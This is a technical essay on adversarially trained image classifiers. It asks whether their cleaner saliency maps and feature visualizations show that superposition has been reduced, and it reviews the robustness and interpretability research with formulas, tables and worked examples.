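# Interpretability of adversarially trained vision models as evidence about superposition

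## Adversarial training, features and superposition

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their input. Researchers developed it for security, but it also interests people who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Maps of the pixels that matter to an adversarially trained classifier's decision often look like an object or part of one, as do images generated to strongly activate one of its neurons. The same methods applied to an ordinary classifier tend to produce something close to noise.

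One proposed explanation relies on superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more properties of the input than it has neurons, with some interference between them. On this account, adversarial training penalizes the interference, so the network represents properties with less overlap and becomes easier to interpret.

### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adding a barely perceptible pattern to an image could make a classifier fail. The same pattern could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

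*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial vulnerability to the linearity of neural networks. A unit computes a weighted sum of many inputs, so tiny shifts in each input, matched to the sign of its weight, add up to a large change in the sum. This explanation does not depend on superposition, because a linear classifier with one direction per class and no features sharing directions would still be vulnerable.

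To study the problem precisely, researchers have to fix what counts as a small change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, use the common definition, which permits any perturbation δ in the set

$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

An attack on an image succeeds if some permitted δ changes the classifier's top answer to a wrong one. The perturbation limit is ε, and p selects the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 4/255 lets an attacker alter every value in the image by up to 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which an attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread across many. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard large collection of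 labelled photographs, typically take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 3 lets an attacker change every value by about 2/255 or turn three pixels from black to white.

RobustBench sets the L-infinity limit at 4/255 for ImageNet. For CIFAR, a dataset of much smaller images, it uses 8/255, or an L2 limit of 0.5. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still follows the ImageNet convention, with its four robust classifiers all trained at 4/255. Interpretability work also relies on L2 models, many of them from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which released a large family of models with L2 limits from 0.01 to 5 and L-infinity limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models on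 unaltered images. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are smaller and larger versions of one common architecture.

| Limit during training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard model) | 69.79% | 75.80% |
| L2, ε = 1 | 62.32% | 70.43% |
| L2, ε = 3 | 53.12% | 62.83% |
| L2, ε = 5 | 45.59% | 56.13% |
| L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 52.49% | 63.86% |
| L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 42.11% | 54.53% |

Robustness is a matter of degree, and a strongly robust model is a worse classifier than a standard one, so any comparison between the two also involves a difference in classification performance.

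### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible over images x with labels y. The version of adversarial training in general use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It puts a second optimisation inside the first:

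$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the permitted perturbation that does the most damage to the current network. The outer minimisation trains the network to do well on the damaged images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice researchers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD):

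1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss. Move every value a fixed step in that direction. (Under an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.)
3. If the image has left the permitted region, project it back to the nearest point inside.
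4. Repeat a few times, then update the network's parameters on the final image in place of the original.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used three steps of 2ε/3, which together are long enough to cross the permitted region.

Danskin's theorem justifies updating on the perturbed image, because it says that the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and a real network meets neither condition, so the evidence for the method is mostly empirical. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the robust network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the robust network's accuracy was 45.8%.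 Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might exist. RobustBench therefore runs a standard ensemble of four attacks.

Mądry and colleagues also found that a small network could learn to classify when trained on clean images, but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD with a large perturbation limit. Wider networks did better. This fits the superposition account, because a network that has to stop packing its features together loses capacity. It also fits Mądry and colleagues' simpler explanation, that a boundary which keeps whole neighbourhoods of images on the right side has to be more complicated than one which separates single points.

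### Features, superposition and interference

A layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, one activation per neuron. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this space, such as a curve facing left, the colour red or a dog's snout. No one has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the one on which a feature is something a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

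Most of the work on superposition assumes linear representation, meaning that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space. The layer's activation vector h is then

$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature i, $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant offset. To read feature j, a later layer takes the dot product of h with $f_j$.

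If every feature direction lay along a single neuron's axis, researchers could interpret a network one neuron at a time. Some neurons, called monosemantic, do respond to a single feature, and the usual example is the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that individual neurons in the higher layers of their networks seemed no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons, and suggested that the information lies in the activation space as a whole.

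Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to represent more features, but the features then interfere with each other. When feature i is active at strength $a_i$, it adds an error of $a_i (f_i \cdot f_j)$ to the reading of feature j, where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two features' directions. This error is zero only if the directions are perpendicular.

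A layer with two neurons can represent five features by giving them directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so activating one feature at strength 1 makes each neighbour read 0.31 when it should read 0. The two directions further away read −0.81. If the read-out subtracts 0.31 from every value and then sets negative values to zero, as the common ReLU function does, the false readings vanish, and the arrangement works as long as only one feature is active at a time. It fails when two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1. Their sum points exactly at the feature between them, which reads 0.62 and survives the subtraction, while the two active features read 0.19 each and are set to zero, so the read-out shows only the inactive feature.

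Superposition benefits a network only when features are sparse, because overlapping features are then rarely active together in ordinary images. It might also help an attacker, who can deliberately nudge many features that each overlap a little with a chosen target. The resulting false signals add up in a combination that almost never occurs in natural data. This resembles the linear explanation of adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues, except that the sum runs over overlapping features, so it would shrink if the features overlapped less.

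### Polysemantic neurons with and without superposition

Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons unavoidable. A layer can represent a feature only if that feature changes the activation of at least one neuron. If every neuron responded to only one feature, each feature would therefore need its own neuron, but in superposition a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. For example, two neurons might represent two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features do not interfere, and a later layer can read each one perfectly. Elhage and colleagues argue that ReLU functions, which act on each neuron separately, give networks some incentive to align features with neurons, but this does not guarantee alignment.

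Redundancy can also make neurons polysemantic. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer as a noisy communication channel. The noise is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction D of neurons. A code with no redundancy loses that fraction of its information at every layer, so a share of (1 − D)^N remains after N layers, while an error-correcting code that spreads each item over many neurons can keep about 1 − D. With 20% dropout and five layers, that is 33% against 80%. Items spread over many neurons have to share them, so pressure to tolerate noise discourages monosemantic neurons. Marshall and Kirchner did not test adversarial perturbations, which are chosen rather than random and alter the image instead of deleting neurons. Still, their argument is a reason to doubt that every kind of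 robustness makes neurons more monosemantic.

Counts of monosemantic neurons are a poor measure of superposition. If robust training only rotated features to align with neurons, the neurons would look much more monosemantic, but the features would be packed just as tightly as before.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because feature directions need not match neurons, researchers try to find them by other means. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a layer in a finished model. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

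$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec} z + b_{dec}.$$

Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's strength on a given input. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$. Gorton and Lewis (2025) made it eight times as long as $h$ when they trained SAEs on robust and standard classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

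With so many directions available, rebuilding h would be trivial without a further constraint, which is that only a few entries of z may be active at once. An L1 SAE imposes this through its loss:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes all activation, which pushes weak entries to zero and, as a side effect, shrinks strong ones. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero instead of using this penalty. It trains on reconstruction error, often with a small extra term to keep directions from becoming permanently inactive.

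L0 is the average number of active SAE entries per input. Allowing more active entries lowers the reconstruction error, so comparing two models means little unless they have the same L0. Gorton and Lewis argue that at equal L0 a layer with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct, because it has more features and more of them are active at a time. This is plausible, but SAE error is still an indirect measure of superposition. An SAE does not count a layer's features, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size, and activations that vary along only a few directions would be easy to reconstruct however the features were arranged.

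### The inference

Elhage and colleagues predicted that if attackers exploit the overlap between features, robust models should have to give up some of that overlap and might be more interpretable as a result. They were hesitant about how far this applies to real networks. Gorton and Lewis go further, arguing that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples and that its reduction explains why neurons in robust models are easier to interpret.

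The argument joins three claims that need separate evidence:

- Adversarial training makes a network more interpretable.
- Adversarial training reduces superposition.
- The network becomes more interpretable *because* superposition falls.

"More interpretable" can refer to several different measurements. The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to the image depends on the whole network, and could look clean even if every neuron were polysemantic. A score for how well people recognise what a neuron responds to concerns one layer and its axes, so improvement on one of these measures does not imply improvement on the other.

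The claim that adversarial training reduces superposition is hard to test in real vision models. Researchers can measure superposition exactly in small artificial networks because they choose the features themselves. No one has a list of the true features of an ImageNet classifier, so the evidence there has to come from proxies such as SAE error.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish, and the other two could be true without it. Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on clean images but that a small perturbation can reverse. People generally cannot recognise these patterns, so a network that ignored them would have gradients and neurons that make more sense to people. It might also have fewer features to fit into each layer, so superposition would fall without having caused the improvement. To test whether superposition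 is the cause, someone would have to change the amount of it in a real classifier without changing which features the classifier learns, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method for controlling superposition in real models yet exists.

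## Input gradients of robust classifiers

A saliency map shows the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to an image's pixels, which measures how strongly a small change in each colour value would affect the output. The first reason to think adversarial training makes networks more interpretable was that it makes these maps look better.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared standard and robust models on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and a subset of ImageNet with its classes merged into broad groups such as dog, bird and insect. They used a small convolutional network for the digits and ResNets for the photographs. On each dataset they trained one model on clean images, one against L-infinity perturbations and one against L2 perturbations. The perturbation limits were modest. On the ImageNet subset they were 0.005 in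 L-infinity, a little over 1/255, and 1 in L2.

They then plotted the gradient of the loss for individual images, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the colours. The gradient followed edges and other visible parts of the object in the robust models, but looked like noise in the standard ones. They judged this by eye, without a metric or human raters, and described the experiments as exploratory.

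They also started from a test image and took repeated gradient steps that raised the loss, letting the image move much further than in training (an L2 distance of 40 on the ImageNet subset, compared with a training limit of 1). The result often looked like an image of another class when the model was robust, but like a noisy copy of the original when the model was standard.

Later work uses the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for both observations, though they are different tests. A single gradient is the slope at one image. An image made by following gradients adds up hundreds of slopes, so a consistent pattern can build up even if it is faint in each one.

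Tsipras and colleagues explained both results by invariance. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, so the network comes to depend on the things people see. This explanation does not involve superposition.

### A linear model whose gradient becomes clean

The same paper has a data model simple enough to work through by hand. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a list of coordinates. The first coordinate equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

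With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.2, there is one strong coordinate, which is right 95% of the time, and 100 weak ones, each with the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of the weak coordinates has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1. It has the wrong sign only if it is more than two standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that reports the sign of the average is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong coordinate.

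An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 2η can shift every coordinate by up to 0.4. Moving each weak coordinate 0.4 towards the wrong label changes the mean of their average from 0.2y to −0.2y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong coordinate is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.4 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only that coordinate is still right 95% of the time.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity limit ε lowers the margin (the score in favour of the correct label) by exactly

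$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Each unit of weight on a weak coordinate therefore adds 0.2 to the margin on average, while a unit on the strong coordinate adds 0.9 (0.95 − 0.05). An attack subtracts 0.4 per unit in both cases, so adversarial training keeps the strong coordinate and drops the weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training with the loss that support vector machines use gives every weak coordinate zero weight when ε is at least 2η.

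The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector. For the classifier that averages, the gradient is small and uniform over 100 coordinates. After adversarial training, it is zero everywhere except at one coordinate. If the coordinates were pixels, the first saliency map would show no clear pattern and the second would mark the one pixel that matters.

This model has no hidden layer. Every property of the input has a coordinate to itself, and no two of them overlap, so there is no superposition before training and none after it. The gradient becomes clean because the classifier uses different inputs. **Aligned gradients alone therefore cannot show that superposition fell.**

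The example shows only that gradients can become clean without reduced superposition. In deep networks, which may be quite different, they might become clean for another reason. Still, something similar happens with real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one put weight only on pixels above a certain correlation. They then trained a linear classifier in the ordinary way on only the best-correlated pixels, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one, so choosing the inputs was enough to produce robustness, at least for that task.

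### Clean gradients without adversarial training

If aligned gradients came from something peculiar to adversarial training, other ways of making a classifier robust should not produce them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

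$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+\epsilon)].$$

Here f is an ordinary network, called the base network, and σ sets the amount of noise. Averaging over the noise makes the output change slowly with the image and mathematically guarantees that no L2 perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

Their base network was an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with added random noise, not on adversarial images. From various starting images, they took 300 gradient steps towards a target class, staying within an L2 distance of 40 from the start. Each step used the average gradient over 20 noisy copies. The results resembled the target class, much as they did for an adversarially trained network, but often lacked global coherence. For example, a synthesized solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. The procedure tended to produce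 one whole object when the noise was higher and to scatter parts of the object around the image when it was lower. Using an adversarially trained base network made little visible difference.

The judgement was again made by eye, on images produced by following gradients rather than on single saliency maps. Randomized smoothing is still useful for the question about superposition because smoothing happens outside the network. The smoothed classifier and its base network have the same weights and hidden layers, so they have the same superposition on any input. Any difference between their gradients comes from averaging.

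Kaur and colleagues compared a smoothed network trained on noisy images with an unsmoothed one trained on clean images, so training could account for part of the difference they saw. But averaging also helps with ordinary networks. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that people can get meaningful maps from non-robust networks by combining the gradients at many points near the image. One such method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of noisy copies of the image, which makes the map clearer without changing the network's weights.

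Superposition may still contribute to noisy gradients, since averaging might work by cancelling interference that varies from one noisy copy to the next. But the map can become clean without any change in the network's superposition.

### Measuring alignment

Judgement by eye leaves open how much alignment a model has, and whether it rises with robustness. Etmann and colleagues proposed a score. They define the robustness of a classifier at an image x as the L2 distance from x to the nearest point with a different answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, weight vector z and no bias term, that distance is

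$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}.$$

The weight vector is also the gradient, so the same expression measures how well the image and its saliency map match. They extend it to any classifier by replacing z with g, the gradient at x of the score for the class that the network predicts:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|}.$$

This is the alignment. It is large when the saliency map resembles the image, and in the linear case it equals robustness exactly.

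Neural networks break the equality in two ways. Their scores include bias terms, and with many classes the distance to the boundary depends on the difference between the top score and its nearest rival, rather than on the top score alone. For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues prove a bound on a linear estimate $\tilde\rho$ of the robustness:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

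Here $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, $\alpha^\dagger$ is the alignment computed with that gradient, and $\beta^\dagger$ is what the bias terms contribute to the difference. If the last term is small, a robust network must have a high $\alpha^\dagger$.

To test the link between robustness and alignment, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times, with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient instead of adversarial training. Stronger penalties gave more robust networks. The median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

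On MNIST, the individual images on which a network was more robust also had higher alignment, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues explain that the median alignment on ImageNet still rose because the inner products between the images and their normalised gradients, which were centred near zero, spread out as the networks became more robust. Since the median inner product was near zero, the gradient pointed against the image in about half the cases, but the alignment score hides the sign by taking the absolute value. The ImageNet result therefore describes the model on average, and the score explains little about any single gradient map.

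They also found that the alignment term's share of the bound on ImageNet grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as robustness increased. They conjecture that the penalty makes the network behave more like a linear model around each image. That change could also make gradients cleaner, and it need not involve the number of features in a layer.

In the linear data model, the gradient that looks hazier to people has the higher alignment score. The median alignment is about 2 for the classifier that averages the 100 weak coordinates and exactly 1 for the robust classifier, which uses only the strong coordinate. The reason is that which classifier is more robust depends on the norm. Moving 100 coordinates by 0.2 each takes a perturbation of L2 length 2, so the averaging classifier is more robust when the perturbation's L2 length is limited and less robust when the change to each coordinate is limited.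 Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, and they list the effect of the choice of norm as an open question.

### Training for aligned gradients

All of this work starts with robustness and looks for alignment. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, went the other way. They trained classifiers on clean images only, with an extra term in the loss:

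$$L_{CE}(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \left[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\; g(x,t)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second compares the gradient for each of the C classes with a target gradient g(x, t), which represents a sensible gradient towards class t. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between them, so it constrains the gradient's direction but not its size. This matters because earlier work had shown that making gradients small gives some robustness.

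The correct gradients are unknown, so the experiments used several substitutes. The simplest points from the image towards a representative of the target class, such as the average of all training images in that class. A more principled version uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into images. The generator moves an image in one direction when asked for class t and in another when no class is specified. Subtracting the second direction from the first gives an estimate of what makes an image look like t.

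The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are below. The attacks are AutoAttack, a standard ensemble.

| Training | Clean images | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| aligned to diffusion-model gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
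| adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for alignment raised accuracy under the L2 attack from zero to within about 5 points of adversarial training, without training on any perturbed images. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-model version reached 65.96% under the L2 attack, compared with 46.04% for L2 adversarial training. It also did better with a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at 61.02% against 42.99%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 25.21%, compared with 2.37% for ordinary training.

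Ganz and colleagues conclude that the connection between alignment and robustness runs in both directions. Their numerical results support this, but the evidence that more alignment gives more robustness is weaker. They checked that the trained models had aligned gradients by looking at images made by following those gradients, so the claim about degree rests on a visual comparison of models trained with different values of λ.

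Researchers also disagree about whether gradient penalties produce aligned gradients. Ganz and colleagues say that none of the work penalizing the size of the gradient exhibits them. But Etmann and colleagues used such a penalty and got clearer saliency maps, and Tsipras and colleagues cite an earlier study of digit and character recognition that found the same. The evidence suggests that penalties do produce some alignment.

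The experiment is ambiguous about superposition, because the extra loss term does not refer to hidden layers. Perhaps a network can only produce a clean gradient by reducing the overlap between its features, and this makes it robust. Or perhaps the term discourages the network from using non-robust features, since a gradient that points at them does not point towards an average image of the class. The ResNet-18 lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy on clean images, as one would expect if it gave up patterns that predict the label. But reducing overlap could cause the same drop, because a network that packs its features less tightly has room for fewer of them.

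### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Most possible pixel arrays look like static. Natural images occupy a small part of the space, which they model as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At any image, a few directions run along the surface, such as one that slightly changes the shape of a dog's ear, while nearly all the others lead off it.

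The gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part pointing off it, and the two are perpendicular. For small random noise u with variance σ² in each pixel, the average squared change in the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f \cdot u)^2 = \sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2 = \sigma^2\left(\|\nabla^{on} f\|^2 + \|\nabla^{off} f\|^2\right).$$

The share of the output's sensitivity due to off-manifold noise equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If a model is much less sensitive to off-manifold noise than to other noise, its gradient lies almost along the manifold of natural images. Srinivas and colleagues think this is why the gradient looks meaningful.

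As the derivation shows, this equivalence is close to a restatement. It doesn't explain why robust training should reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular, since a limit on the size of a perturbation treats all directions alike. They argue that the classification loss treats directions differently. If we penalize the squared size of the gradient, shrinking the part along the manifold conflicts with classification because the classes differ along the manifold, while the off-manifold part can shrink without this conflict because no training image lies in those directions. The penalty therefore removes the off-manifold part first.

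This argument is exact for a linear model. If all the training images lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace never affects predictions on them, and any amount of weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) removes it. This is a second way a gradient can become cleaner in a model without hidden layers. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, robust training discards coordinates that do carry information about the label, and the model loses accuracy as a result.

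Srinivas and colleagues do not have a rigorous proof for deep networks and rely on experiments. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at many strengths of gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and L2 adversarial training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how far the output moved under on-manifold and off-manifold noise. To score alignment, they compared each model's gradient with the one from a diffusion model, using LPIPS, a similarity measure that is based on the activations of an image classifier and agrees well with human judgements. They found the same three regimes with each training method:

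- **Weak robustness.** The models are accurate, but they are more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Their gradients look like noise.
- **Moderate ("Bayes-aligned") robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. Accuracy holds up, and the gradients are at their most similar to the diffusion model's.
- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls too. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less aligned again.

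In the robust models that Salman and colleagues released for full-size ImageNet, alignment rose with the strength of training. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, training further into the excessive regime led to the same decline in accuracy and alignment.

The name "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given exact knowledge of how the data are generated. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the smallest set of pixels that carries all the information about the label, and a distractor, the rest. They prove that the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier lies entirely on the signal, and hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal. To test this, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. An adversarially trained network was much more robust to noise on the letter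 than to noise on the digit, and the gap was wider than for a standard network.

I think the hypothesis is less certain than the measurements. In the linear data model, all 101 coordinates carry information about the label, so all of them are signal. The Bayes-optimal score there has a gradient of 2.94 on the strong coordinate and 0.4 on each weak one. That classifier is right 99.2% of the time, but only 9.8% of the time when an attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 0.4. Its gradient lies on the signal only because every coordinate is signal, and it is hazy. If photographs contain many weak patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, then the best possible classifier would have a gradient that people find hard to read. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation: where the whole image is signal, even the Bayes-optimal gradient does not single out any part of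 it.

### What would make gradients informative about superposition

Superposition does make a prediction about gradients. In the linear picture h = Σ a_i f_i + b, with directions of unit length, the gradient of a reading of feature j with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x (h \cdot f_j) = \nabla_x a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (f_i \cdot f_j)\, \nabla_x a_i.$$

The first term is the gradient of feature j. The sum is interference from the gradients of other features, each weighted by its feature's overlap with feature j. In the pentagon arrangement, if the five feature gradients have equal length and are perpendicular to each other, interference makes up 60% of the total gradient's squared length. That much interference could make a saliency map look like noise.

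But a saliency map shows only the total. Robust training could clean it up by shrinking the overlaps, which is the superposition account. It could also make the network represent different features, whose individual gradients $\nabla_x a_i$ are cleaner. Telling these apart requires estimating the feature directions in a layer, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and computing the two terms separately for a standard and a robust model. If the overlaps stay the same and the first term becomes much cleaner, superposition in that layer is not the explanation. However, the gradient of a single feature passes through all the earlier layers and can pick up interference there, so the comparison has to start near the pixels and work upwards.

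An easier test is to measure alignment and some proxy for superposition on the same networks, including models that got their clean gradients in other ways, such as the noise-trained networks of Kaur and colleagues and the models that Ganz and colleagues trained for alignment directly. If lower superposition is what makes gradients clean, the proxy should be lower in all of these models than in a standard network. In the excessive regime, alignment gets worse as training gets stronger. If the proxy keeps falling there, lower superposition no longer goes with better alignment.

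Small networks with known features allow a stricter test. In the linear data model, the gradient could become clean because some coordinates were robust and others were not. With synthetic data, an experimenter can make every feature equally robust and equally useful, which removes any reason to drop one kind in favour of another, and then vary how many features share a hidden layer. If adversarial training still makes the gradients cleaner, and the effect grows with the number of features sharing the layer, that would be evidence for superposition, because the linear model could not produce the same result.

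## Images optimised from robust representations

Tsipras and colleagues altered images along a robust classifier's gradients to raise its loss, and with large enough changes, an image of one class came to look like another. Researchers can use the same method to raise any activation inside a network. An image altered until a chosen neuron responds strongly is called a feature visualization. Because it concerns a single neuron, it bears more directly on superposition than a saliency map of the whole classifier does.

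### How feature visualization works

The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes:

1. Choose a unit. This can be a neuron, a direction in a layer, or a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image).
2. Start from some image, often random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and move the image a small step along it.
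4. Repeat a few hundred times.

On a standard network, optimising an image usually raises the activation, but the image either still resembles the starting point or fills with unrecognisable patterns. We would expect this if each step adds a noisy gradient to the image.

The usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra constraint that favours images people can read. Total variation smoothing adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels:

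$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right].$$

A smoothness penalty can sum the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 224 pixels that alternate between −a and a, each of the 223 neighbouring pairs differs by 2a, so the penalty is 223 × 4a². For a smooth ramp from −a to a, it is only 4a²/223, about 50,000 times less. Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel reverses its sign when it moves by one pixel, so its contributions from different steps tend to cancel, while a broad shape survives. Frequency penalties suppress fine detail directly or make coarse patterns grow faster during optimisation.

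A regulariser adds information about natural images to the picture, so when the result looks like a feather, it is hard to tell how much of the resemblance came from the network.

### Reconstructing an image from its representation

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested what plain gradient steps without regularisers would produce on a robust network. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers with an L2 perturbation limit of 3, on full ImageNet and on the nine-group subset that Tsipras and colleagues had used. On the subset, the robust network correctly classified 92.39% of clean images and 81.91% of attacked images, compared with 98.01% and 4.74% for the standard network. On full ImageNet, the figures were 57.90% and 35.16% for the robust network, and 76.13% and 0.13% for the standard one.

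They define the representation R(x) as the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The classifier's output is a linear function of these numbers. To reconstruct a target image x₂ from its representation, they start from an unrelated image x₁ and look for the change that brings the two representations together:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With the standard network, the optimised image usually still looks like the starting image x₁, although its representation nearly equals that of the target x₂. With the robust network, the optimised image comes to resemble x₂, even when the optimisation starts from noise, or when the target is an artificial pattern or belongs to a class absent from the training data.

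Most of this evidence consists of pictures, with one exception. Engstrom and colleagues measured how close the image's representation could get to the target when the image could move only a limited distance from x₁. The standard network's representation came close after small moves, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was far above the 3 used in training. Adversarial training therefore affected the representation well outside the region it directly constrains.

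The same tool can interpolate between two images by averaging their representations in some proportion and reconstructing an image from the average. Averaging the pixels instead gives a double exposure, whereas the reconstructions from the robust network pass through plausible intermediate images. This result is also only visual.

Superposition could explain why standard networks fail the reconstruction test, but a layer with no overlap between features could also fail it. In the pentagon arrangement, an image that contains two non-neighbouring features could have the same representation as one that contains only the feature between them, even if the images look very different. In a layer without overlap, if some features are non-robust, an optimiser can set them to the target's values without making the image look like the target. Every ResNet-50 also compresses about 150,000 pixel values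 into 2,048 numbers at this layer, so many different images must have nearly the same representation with or without superposition.

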